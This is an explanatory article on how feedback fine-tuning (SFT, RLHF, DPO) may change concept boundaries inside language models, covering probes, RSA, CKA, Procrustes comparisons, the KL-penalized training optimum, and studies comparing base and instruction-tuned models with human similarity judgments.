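# How feedback fine-tuning changes the concepts inside a language model

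## What a concept boundary inside a model is, and how it is measured

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on trillions of words. Its developers then train it further on example answers, on judgments about which of two answers is better, and often on problems whose solutions a program can check. Feedback fine-tuning is an umbrella term for the further training that relies on demonstrations, preferences or ratings, and it accounts for much of the difference between a raw text predictor and a usable assistant. It certainly changes a model's answers, but it is much less clear whether it also changes the categories into which the model sorts its inputs, and whether such a change brings those categories closer to the ones people use. Machine-learning researchers, psychologists and neuroscientists have all collected evidence on the question, but their methods measure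 different things.

Suppose someone sends a colleague a third message in one evening: "Everyone can see you're ignoring me." Some people would call this harassment and others would call it rude, but a model that screens a company's chat has to choose one. Suppose the model allowed the message before fine-tuning and flags it afterwards. The training may have changed how the model represents hostile messages in general. It may have moved this message across the boundary between rudeness and harassment, either toward the side where most people would put it or away from it. Or it may have left the internal representation unchanged and only taught the model to answer moderation questions differently. How far the representation moved, whether it moved closer to people's judgments, and whether only the answers changed are separate questions, and a study that answers one often leaves the others open.

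### Hidden states and layers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an adjustment to every list, computed partly from the lists of earlier tokens. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully open model with 27 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. A twenty-token message produces 540 hidden states in that model, which contain more than a million numbers in total.

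A hidden state of 2,048 numbers is a point in 2,048-dimensional space, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a map. Single coordinates seldom mean anything a person could name. Distances and directions between points are more useful. If the model treats two messages as similar, their hidden states tend to be close together.

Each message produces many hidden states, so a researcher has to choose how to use them. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning and tool use, takes the state after each layer has added its adjustments. *PRISM* (2026), a study of the later stages of training, averages the states over all the tokens of a prompt. The choice can matter because an average over a long, mostly polite message may obscure the one phrase that makes it hostile.

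After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token and uses those probabilities to choose the next token of its answer. The answer therefore depends on the hidden states, but it leaves out much of the information they contain.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a vast collection of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights whenever the prediction is poor. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, this stage supplies most of a model's knowledge and its general command of language. The result is called a base model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that base models are generally not yet suited to practical uses. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions. But it has processed many sentences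 about harassment, so it already has that category before fine-tuning begins.

A model labeled "base" may have had further training after pretraining. Liu and colleagues pretrained a model on 7.1 trillion tokens, continued with about 100 billion more selected for science and reasoning, and called the result Base. Developers call this intermediate round mid-training.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The training data is different, but the learning rule is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on openly documented training data, explains. When the prompts are instructions, SFT is usually called instruction tuning.

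Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but, according to the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026), needs no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop.

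The preferred answers in preference data are often not chosen by people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the data used to train OLMo 3, an open model family. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's DPO pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. If training on such pairs moves a model's concept closer to how people understand it, the human influence must come indirectly, through whatever shaped the larger model.

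In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than a person checks the model's answers. It tests, for example, whether a sum is correct or whether the model followed an instruction, and the model gets a reward if it passes. No such program exists for harassment, so RLVR can change the model's concept of harassment only as a side effect.

OLMo 3 and another open recipe, Tülu 3, run SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. Comparing the base model with the finished one therefore shows only the combined effect of all the stages. Liu and colleagues published a saved copy of their model after every major stage, so the model can be compared before and after each one. Even then, the comparison for DPO only shows how it changes a model that has already gone through SFT.

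### Regions, directions and edges

A concept boundary inside a model is the edge of a decision region, which is the set of points in hidden-state space that the model assigns to one class. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that the natural concepts people use occupy convex regions in a space of similarities, meaning that if two items belong to a concept, so does everything on the straight line between them. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) applies this proposal to the decision regions of neural networks.

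One of their tests shows how to find that edge. They take the hidden states of two items that the model puts in the same class, mark ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, and feed each point into the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that the model still puts in that class. Because the network's own later layers determine where the boundary lies, this test is closer to the definition than most alternatives.

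Tětková and colleagues found roughly convex regions in models of images, sound, movement, text and medical pictures, both before and after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning generally made the regions more convex. However, their fine-tuning used explicit class labels, such as the topic of a newsgroup post, which specify the categories far more directly than preference pairs do. Also, a pretrained network doesn't output class labels, so they trained a linear classifier on its last layer to produce them. Any region that a linear classifier assigns to a class is convex, so convexity at the last layer is a mathematical consequence of using that classifier and isn't evidence about the model.

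In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) collect the hidden states of items that show a concept and take their average direction as an axis. They then fit a cone around the axis, just wide enough to contain the points, and cut it off at the points' smallest and largest distances from the origin. Comparing the cones at two stages of training shows whether the concept's axis has turned and whether its examples have spread out or moved closer together.

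A region fitted to a concept's examples can contain most new examples without separating them well from non-examples. For concepts that people had labelled in running text, the cones in a 1.5-billion-parameter model contained about 94% of new examples. But when Tang and colleagues mixed examples and non-examples in equal numbers, only about 57% of the items inside the cones were real examples.

A simpler picture treats a concept as a direction in the model's representation space. Messages further along the harassment direction are steadily more like harassment, and the boundary is the point where they start to count as harassment. This boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the direction. The picture is easy to work with but surely too simple for many concepts, since people's own categories tend to have gradual boundaries.

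Researchers use probes to measure a concept boundary. To build a probe for harassment, a researcher collects labelled messages and records their hidden states at one layer, without changing the model. The researcher then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is positive when the hidden state *h* comes from a harassing message and negative when it comes from a harmless one. The boundary is the set of points where the score is zero. The researcher then tests how well the probe works on messages that were not used to fit it.

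An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum of the hidden-state values can pick up the distinction, but not that the model relies on it when it answers. With enough dimensions, a probe can have some success even on a poor representation, so *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) fits the same read-out on an untrained network and reports the difference. The probe's boundary also depends on its labels, so if the people who labelled the messages share one view of workplace manners, the boundary reflects that view.

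### Comparing whole arrangements

A probe covers one concept at a time. To compare a model's concepts in general with people's, researchers need a human equivalent of hidden states, which psychologists get by asking people to compare items. In a triplet task, the participant sees three items and either picks the odd one out or decides which of two is more like the third. Forcing a choice avoids a problem with numerical scales, where one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

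Studies of language models repeatedly use two collections of such judgments. The THINGS project gathered 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people about 1,854 everyday objects, and an algorithm placed the objects in a space so that those people grouped together were close. The second collection, the three-terms task, uses words. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,539 of its triplets, each with at least 17 human judgments and a clear majority. For one triplet, people judged whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat". Most chose "meow", but "rat" was closer in every pretrained model in the study.

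The models' choice there is hardly an error, because the task doesn't specify which kind of closeness counts. A rat is the same kind of thing as a cat, and a meow is a sound a cat makes. The triplet task also has a more basic limit for studying boundaries, because it measures relative distance and not whether an item belongs to a concept. If a participant judges the message about being ignored to be closer to an insult than to a reminder about a deadline, we still don't know whether that person would call it harassment.

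When researchers compare how people and a model arrange the same items, or how a model arranges them before and after training, the two arrangements have no shared coordinate system. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) points out that a dimension in one network has no counterpart in another network, still less in a brain recording. Researchers therefore usually compare the relations among items and discard the coordinates. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced one of the most popular measures, but it still calls the whole problem "ill-defined", because nobody has settled which aspects of a representation should count.

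Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came to machine learning from neuroscience. For each system, researchers compute a table of the distances between every pair of items (*N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs for *N* items). They then correlate the two systems' tables, usually by rank, which gives 1 when both tables put the pairs in the same order from closest to farthest. Rank correlation ignores the size of the distances, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) states explicitly. It also weights every pair equally, including pairs that differ in ways irrelevant to the concept. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that these irrelevant differences can dominate the comparison, so that two networks that do the same job look arbitrarily different.

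Centered kernel alignment (CKA) has become the standard choice for a model before and after training. Put the hidden states of the items in a table *X* for one model and *Y* for the other, one row per item, and subtract each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where the bars stand for the overall size of a table, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value runs from 0 to 1, and a falling value between checkpoints is the usual sign of representational drift, meaning change in the hidden states for the same inputs as training proceeds. Because the entries enter as squares, the widest differences among items carry most of the weight.

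*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) shows that CKA can also fall steadily as points shift in ways that leave the classes just as easy to separate with a flat surface. A low CKA therefore does not by itself show that a boundary has moved.

Procrustes analysis removes differences in position, orientation and overall size between two arrangements by sliding, rotating and uniformly resizing one until its points fall as near as possible to the matching points of the other. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) use it in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* to compare models with people. They report R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared distance left after the fit to the total variance of the human arrangement. An R² of 0.4 would mean that the model's fitted arrangement accounts for 40% of the variance in the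 human one.

Papers in this area often use "alignment" to mean close agreement between a model's similarity structure and people's. "Human-likeness" is a less confusing name for this agreement, because in AI safety "alignment" means acting on human values and intentions.

### Four items on a line

A small example shows how these measures can disagree. Four messages lie on a line in hidden-state space. Two are harmless, A1 at −2 and A2 at −1, and two are harassment, B1 at 1 and B2 at 2. The boundary is at 0, and a probe scores each message by its position on the line. Training could then change the hidden states in one of three ways.

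Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees leaves every distance unchanged, so RSA, CKA and Procrustes R² all equal 1. But the four messages now lie at right angles to the direction the old probe measures, so it scores all four zero. A new probe fitted to the rotated states separates them perfectly.

Moving all four messages 3 units to the right also preserves every straight-line distance between them. Each message now has a positive score, so the old probe classifies all four as harassment. RSA would detect the shift with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two points as measured from the origin, but not with straight-line distance.

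The third change moves only A2, the borderline message, from −1 to 0.5, across the boundary. Its distance from A1 grows from 1 to 2.5, while its distance from B1 shrinks from 2 to 0.5 and its distance from B2 from 3 to 1.5. The other three distances stay the same, with A1–B1 at 3, A1–B2 at 4 and B1–B2 at 1. The rank correlation between the six original distances and the six new ones is about 0.62.

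| | Rotate all by 90° | Slide all by 3 | Move only A2 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distance, by rank) | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Procrustes R² | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Old probe, messages on the original side | none (all score 0) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| New probe, fitted to the original labels | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In the bottom row, after A2 has moved, the harmless messages are at −2 and 0.5 and the harassing ones at 1 and 2, so a new probe with its boundary at 0.75 classifies every message correctly. Researchers who refit the probe after each stage of training may therefore report that the concept is intact even though a message has crossed the original boundary. Keeping the old probe reveals that change, but it also flags rotations that are harmless because the later layers have rotated to match, leaving the network's overall computation exactly the same.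 Researchers can distinguish most of these cases by using both probes and checking the model's answers.

Real studies use more than four items, which makes a crossing harder to see. Studdiford and colleagues compare 128 object concepts, which form 8,128 pairs. When one item crosses a boundary, its distances to the other 127 change, which is 1.6% of the table.

Borderline items also need to move the least to change category. If 127 messages sit in two tight groups at −1 and 1, and one doubtful message moves from −0.1 to 0.1, that message changes category, but CKA along that line is still about 0.9997. *PRISM* reports CKA above 0.998 at every layer between models before and after reinforcement learning, and concludes that reinforcement learning added no further shift. It used 200 prompts each from an encyclopedia, general web pages and school mathematics. The result is convincing evidence that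 the broad arrangement of such texts stayed the same, but it cannot rule out movement at the edge of a particular concept, especially one that rarely appears in the prompts.

The choice of items may matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski tested this on speech, where acoustics provides an independent standard for how vowels should be arranged. Pretrained speech models led simple sound features by 0.0545 on the RSA scale, but two analysts who each picked five English vowel categories at random would have reported leads that differed by 0.146 on average. Vowels are very different from moral categories, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The problem itself should, because all these measures take their list of items as given. For example, a list of obvious threats and obvious pleasantries will look stable under almost any training.

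### Hidden states against answers

All of the measures so far can start from hidden states, but a researcher can also use only the model's answers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* how the two relate. If two models answer differently, their hidden states must differ at some layer, unless the final step from hidden state to answer explains the difference. But models with quite different hidden states can give the same answers. So a changed verdict on the message about being ignored is some evidence of internal change, but weak evidence of where it happened. A researcher can learn very little about the inside of the model from an unchanged verdict.

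Studdiford and colleagues studied models' concepts through their answers rather than their hidden states. They asked each of 77 models about 35,000 questions of the form "which item is most similar to this one", built a 30-dimensional map from the answers, and compared it with the human map using Procrustes R². They chose answers partly because nobody has a general method for finding which part of a model holds its knowledge of meaning, so comparing hidden states across model families may mean comparing parts that don't correspond. They also argue that giving people and models the same test is fair to both. However, the score then depends on both how a model arranges concepts and how well it handles questions in a prescribed format, and SFT trains the second skill directly. Base models also saw a slightly different prompt, with the word "Answer:" added at the end.

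Linhardt and colleagues tested models' hidden states and their answers on the same word triplets. For hidden states, they counted the word with the smaller angle to the anchor word as the model's choice. For answers, they asked the instruction-tuned models the question in words. The score is the share of choices that match the human majority, and individual people average 0.82.

| Instruction-tuned model | From hidden states | From answers |
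|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OpenELM-3B | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The smallest models arrange words in their hidden states almost as people do, but their answers are slightly worse than random guessing. OpenELM-3B gave no valid answers. The hidden-state column shows the best result over all layers, while the answers get one attempt. Khaous and Wisniewski found that picking the best layer accounted for nearly half of the margin in their own comparison, but this advantage is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.36. The gap has closed for the larger models, so answer-based scores can rise from one model to the next because the next model understands the question better, even if the concepts haven't changed.

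## What the training objectives predict

RLHF and DPO each have a formula for the best possible result of training. Real training only approaches that result, but we can use the formula to calculate what should happen to a message near the edge of harassment. The formula still leaves much about the model's internals undetermined.

### Reward minus a penalty

Write π(*y*|*x*) for the probability that a model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) for the same probability under the reference model, which is the copy that training starts from. The reference model has usually been through SFT already, so it isn't the base model. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for the answer. RLHF looks for the model that maximizes

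average *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log[π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)] over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the model that maximizes the objective would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if that answer scores well only because it is unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

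Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the optimum:

π*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

The optimal policy π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and *Z*(*x*) rescales the results to sum to 1. To prove this, we can move the reward inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log *Z*(*x*), averaged over prompts. The second term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is π = π*.

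DPO gets to the same optimum from pairs of answers. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a person prefers answer *y*₁ to *y*₂ with probability σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Solving the optimum for the reward gives *r* = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log *Z*(*x*). The unknown *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the choice model gives a loss that contains no reward model at all. With *y*₊ for the preferred answer and *y*₋ for the rejected one, it is the average over pairs of

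−log σ( β log[π(*y*₊|*x*)/π_ref(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*₋|*x*)/π_ref(*y*₋|*x*)] ).

The predicted preferences and the optimal policy depend only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes neither.

### Moving the harassment boundary

Suppose a model must answer yes or no to "Is this harassment?", yes earns 1 more reward than no on every message, and β is 0.5. At the optimum, the odds of yes rise by a factor of exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4. If a message's probability of yes was 0.50 under the reference model, it rises to 0.88, and a probability of 0.05 rises to 0.28. Messages that now have a 0.50 probability of yes had a probability of 0.12 under the reference model.

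The first message stops at 0.88 because of the penalty. Going to 1 would raise the average reward by 0.50 but add a penalty of 0.35, for a net gain of 0.15. Stopping at 0.88 raises the average reward by 0.38 and adds a penalty of 0.16, for a larger net gain of 0.22.

| Reference probability of yes | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | above 0.999 |
| 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | above 0.999 |
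| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.999 |

Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. These values mean little without the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio *r*/β enters the formula.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means people prefer yes in 73% of comparisons. The trained model's probability of yes matches that figure only for messages where the probability was 0.27 before training. So even with a perfect reward model, the optimum doesn't reproduce the spread of human opinion.

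A realistic reward would favor yes on some messages and no on others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimum in a form that covers this case:

new log odds = reference log odds + (reward difference)/β.

The new boundary lies where the right-hand side is zero. It stays close to the reference model's boundary when β is large and moves toward the line where the reward difference changes sign as β shrinks. The reward model determines that line, so the line reflects human judgment only as accurately as the reward model does.

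The model still usually answers no to the message that ended at 0.28, although yes has the higher reward. Yang and colleagues conclude from such cases that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reward difference is large enough to make the preferred answer the more likely one. But the algebra above works for either sign, and they acknowledge that RLHF's own optimum also leaves this message at 0.28. Their condition seems better understood as a limit on what either method guarantees. DPO gives a pair less weight as the model moves from the reference toward the preferred answer, whether or not that answer has become the more likely one. With β at 0.5, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 once the log odds have risen by 2, whether the message started at 0.05 or 0.50.

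This all describes one round of training. If developers then make the trained model the new reference and train again with the same rewards, the log odds rise by another 2. The message that started with a probability of 0.05 reaches 0.28 after one round, 0.74 after two and 0.96 after three, so the penalty slows the movement but does not limit it. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study such loops in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, using a close relative of DPO in which the model also supplies the answers that people compare. They prove that the probabilities can collapse onto a few answers when preferences are consistently ordered, and can oscillate when preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

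### The same answers from different hidden states

Every term in these objectives is a probability or a reward. Hidden states don't appear, so any internal arrangement that produces the right probabilities satisfies the objectives equally well.

If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, one model's final hidden states are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, as long as the final hidden states and the output vectors fill the available dimensions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates this known result. The transformation preserves everything that can be recovered with a newly fitted linear probe, but it can stretch and shear the space, changing the distances that RSA and CKA rely on. The result doesn't cover earlier layers.

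The restriction no longer holds when two models' probabilities are close but not identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation closely aligns their final hidden states. They start with a model whose hidden states form one cluster per answer, then build a second model with the clusters in a different order. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models assign more probability to the same answers, which shrinks the divergence. In their simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the two sets of hidden states, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001. Two such models could give nearly the same answers even if one represented harassment near rudeness and the other represented it near weather reports.

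A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), does give a bound that connects the two, but it is very loose. It limits the distance between two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The squared distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the models' KL divergence, where both models give every token a probability of at least τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

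The same paper shows the gap in trained networks. A teacher network learned to classify synthetic pictures of birds, and student networks learned to match its output probabilities by minimizing KL divergence. The students classified with 93% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 91%. But a linear probe for attributes such as crest color was 92% accurate on the teacher and 6% accurate on the students, where guessing would be 3% accurate. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept much more of this information, with probe accuracies of 72% and 75% for two versions of the method.

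These are image networks, and the students didn't begin as copies of the teacher. A fine-tuned language model does begin as a copy of its reference, and gradual training may put little pressure on it to rearrange its clusters. The theorem and the bird experiment show that the representation can change even when the KL divergence is small, but not that fine-tuning will change it. Training experiments are needed to show what KL penalties do to hidden states in practice.

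### A changed readout or a changed representation

The harassment example has at least two internal explanations. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering language models, gives the identity that separates them. For a choice between two single tokens,

log odds of yes = *h* · *v*,

where *h* is the final hidden state and *v* is the output vector for "yes" minus the output vector for "no". Training can raise the log odds by 2 through either factor.

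Changing the readout, *v*, or the representation, *h*, can produce the same answers. Suppose one coordinate of *h* equals 4 for every message. Adding 0.5 to the same coordinate of *v* then raises every log odds by exactly 2 and leaves the hidden states unchanged. Adding 2*v*/‖*v*‖² to every hidden state also raises every log odds by 2, but leaves *v* unchanged. This second change shifts every hidden state by the same vector, so the straight-line distances between them stay the same.

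A reward that varies from message to message can require more than this. A new *v* can only add a weighted sum of the numbers already in *h*. Suppose the raters count a message as harassment when it comes from the recipient's manager, but no weighted sum of the reference model's final hidden state indicates who the sender is. Then no change to *v* can produce the answers they want, and the earlier layers have to change. Researchers can test whether a linear function of the old hidden states predicts the new log odds on messages not used to fit it. If it does, changing *v* would have been enough, though training may still have changed the earlier layers.

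| Observation | Only the output vectors for yes and no changed | Only the hidden states changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for the same messages | identical | different at one or more layers |
| Old hidden states with new output vectors | new answers | old answers |
| New hidden states with old output vectors | old answers | new answers |
| Same question with A and B as the answers | no change | the boundary may move here too |
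| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | may also drift toward yes | may stay the same |

The swaps in the middle rows assume that both versions of the model use the same coordinates. If training had rotated the hidden states and the output vectors together, the model's answers would be unchanged, but both swaps would produce nonsense. This is less of a concern for two stages of one model than for two models trained separately. The last row is only suggestive, because a readout change would also be limited to questions about harassment if it acted on a coordinate that is active only for those questions.

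Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the layers, so the hidden states are unlikely to stay identical. *MetaSteer* points out that, for a single token, the gradient of the log odds with respect to the hidden state *h* is parallel to *v*, which means the loss pushes earlier layers to move *h* along *v*. *MetaSteer*'s method trains only a small change to the model's attention layers, so its effect on the answers has to pass through the hidden states, but that effect could still be just a shift along *v*. Some researchers argue that fine-tuning is superficial in roughly this sense.

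### Why learning a category might change the representation

The best reason to expect more than a shift comes from research on how people learn categories. Two colors on opposite sides of the line between green and blue look more different than two greens, even when the wavelengths are equally far apart. Psychologists call this categorical perception, in which people see differences between categories as larger and differences within a category as smaller. The effect is largely innate for colors, but learning can also produce it. After people learn to sort unfamiliar patterns by trial and error with corrective feedback, they may judge patterns from different categories as less alike than before, and sometimes patterns from the same category as more alike.

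Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, reproduced this in a small network. Each item was a list of *N* features with values of 1 or −1. Of these, *k* differed consistently between two categories and the rest were random. The network first learned to reconstruct items from noisy copies, with no information about categories. It then learned to name the category from corrective feedback until it was right 99% of the time. The researchers measured average distances between items in the hidden layer before and after the feedback.

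Feedback generally moved the categories further apart and the members of each category closer together, because the network gave more weight to the features that distinguished the categories and less to the others. The size of the effect depended on *k*, how many features separated the categories. When most did, exposure to unlabelled examples had already pulled the categories apart and feedback changed little, just as someone who has seen hundreds of unlabelled pictures of cats and cars only needs to learn the two names. The effect grew as *k* fell, but at the lowest values the whole space shrank so much that the gap between the categories narrowed again.

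If we treat pretraining as the exposure phase and feedback fine-tuning as the correction, feedback should do little to the distance between death threats and lunch invitations, which a base model surely separates already. It should do more for categories that depend on a few details ordinary text doesn't emphasize, such as messages that break a company's rule about contact after working hours.

The analogy is loose, though. Thériault and colleagues trained their network with a category label for every item and no penalty for moving away from its starting point. Preference pairs rarely include category labels, and RLHF and DPO both penalize changes in the model's outputs. A language model also starts fine-tuning with a working readout, so it can often get the reward without rearranging its internal representations.

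### The boundary between 9 and 10

Warping in a finished language model doesn't have to come from feedback, or even from learning a meaningful category. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for warping in numbers, where the step from 9 to 10 adds a digit. The study put the numbers from 4 to 20 into ordinary sentences and recorded the hidden states of six models. It compared two predictions of the distances between those hidden states. One used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and the other also added a fixed amount for every pair on opposite sides of 10.

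The second prediction fitted better in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. Rank correlation rose by 0.02 to 0.09 at the boundary of 10, and by 0.16 to 0.48 at the boundary of 100. The gain disappeared when Cacioli placed the supposed boundary at 15, and also at the boundary between cold and hot temperatures. Cacioli concludes that a break in the input format is enough to cause warping, without any knowledge of what the category means.

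Format and learning can't be separated that cleanly. Llama-3 receives both "9" and "10" as single tokens, and a token's identity number doesn't indicate how many digits it stands for. The warping must therefore come from how the two numbers appear in text, which the model learned in pretraining. The temperature result is also weak evidence against learned categories, because people don't agree on where hot begins, and the same problem applies to harassment.

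The study does compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, but only for one pair:

| | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in correlation at 10 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Gain in correlation at 100 | 0.305 | 0.319 |
| Extra variance in distances explained by crossing 10 | 6.7% | 5.0% |

The warping at the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers was there before instruction tuning and hardly changed afterwards. This fits the prediction from the 2018 network, since the base model already separated the two groups. But it is a poor test of learning from feedback, because nobody fine-tunes a chat model to make that distinction. The result does show why researchers need to check the base model before attributing a stretched boundary in a chat model to fine-tuning.

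The warped layers may not matter much for the answers either. When asked whether a number had one digit or two, only Gemma and Qwen switched answers near 10. The instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Phi models did not, despite the warping in their hidden states. Cacioli also pushed the instruction-tuned Llama's hidden states along the direction that separates the two groups and measured the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger. The push changed confidence by 0.62 at layer 5 but by only 0.02 at layer 16, where the warping was much clearer. So even if feedback stretched the space around harassment, researchers would need a similar intervention to find out whether the stretching affects what the model flags.

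## Similarity judgments from base and fine-tuned models

The training objectives don't determine a model's internals, so researchers have to measure whether fine-tuning brings its concepts closer to people's. The most direct measurements use similarity judgments. Studdiford and colleagues compared the answers of 77 open models with human choices about everyday objects, and Linhardt and colleagues compared the hidden states of 32 models with human choices about words. Both found that instruction-tuned models agree with people more than base models do, but a change in concepts may not explain the difference. Base models may be bad at answering questions, and a few very large numbers in a hidden state can mask an arrangement that was already human-like before fine-tuning.

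### The human map of objects

The human data for the study of answers is the THINGS collection of odd-one-out choices, which participants made by looking at pictures. Its 1,854 objects form more than a billion possible triplets, so even 4.7 million choices cover less than half a percent of them. An algorithm called SPoSE fills in the rest. It gives every object *i* a list *x*ᵢ of numbers that are zero or positive, and defines the similarity of two objects as *s*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ. Picking *k* as the odd one out amounts to choosing *i* and *j* as the most similar pair, and SPoSE predicts that people do this with probability

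exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)].

If lion and bear have a similarity of 3, lion and taxi 1, and bear and taxi 0.5, then about 82% of people should choose the taxi as the odd one out. The algorithm searches for the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero so that the remaining dimensions are easier to interpret. Because the result pools many people's choices, it may not match how any one participant sees the objects.

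Studdiford and colleagues took 128 of the objects, chosen to vary in size, familiarity, and whether they are alive or man-made. They built each model's map with an algorithm other than SPoSE, but this makes little difference. When they ran both algorithms on the same human judgments of 77 concepts, the two maps matched with an R² of 0.99. The switch from pictures to words matters more, because the list includes "mouse", "bow", "fly" and "tank", which are ambiguous as words but not as photographs.

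### Tuned models against their own base models

The models' Procrustes R² scores against the human map ranged from 0.025 to 0.492. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of these scores in a regression on all the recorded model properties, with a separate intercept for each model family. Its coefficient was 0.13 (standard error 0.024), so a tuned model's map accounted for about 13 percentage points more of the variance in the human map than an otherwise similar base model's. The result held when Studdiford and colleagues repeated the analysis on random subsets of 50 models. It also held for 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "alienation".

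The 77 models in the regression differ in more than tuning, so the effect of tuning has to be separated from those other differences. For example, a model's maximum text length also predicted its score, even though a triplet question is only one line long. Newer models tend to accept longer texts, so the results may partly reflect general improvements in training.

The complete ranking includes both a base and a tuned version of 18 models, which allows a simpler comparison. The tuned version scored higher in 15 of the 18 pairs, and the average gain was 0.14, almost the same as the regression's estimate. The two versions in each pair share an architecture and a pretraining run, so the gain must come from the later training or from how the study tested them.

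| Model | Base R² | Tuned R² | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 | +0.355 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 | +0.317 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.178 | 0.440 | +0.262 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 | +0.129 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 | +0.064 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.092 | 0.085 | −0.007 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 | −0.072 |

The gains differ mostly because the base scores differ. The tuned versions of the five Qwen and larger Gemma models in the table all score between 0.43 and 0.50, while their base versions score between 0.10 and 0.37. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scores less than half as high as that of Gemma 2 27B, though it is newer and about the same size. It probably scored low because it answered the questions badly, not because its concepts of things like guitars, banjos and lions are much poorer.

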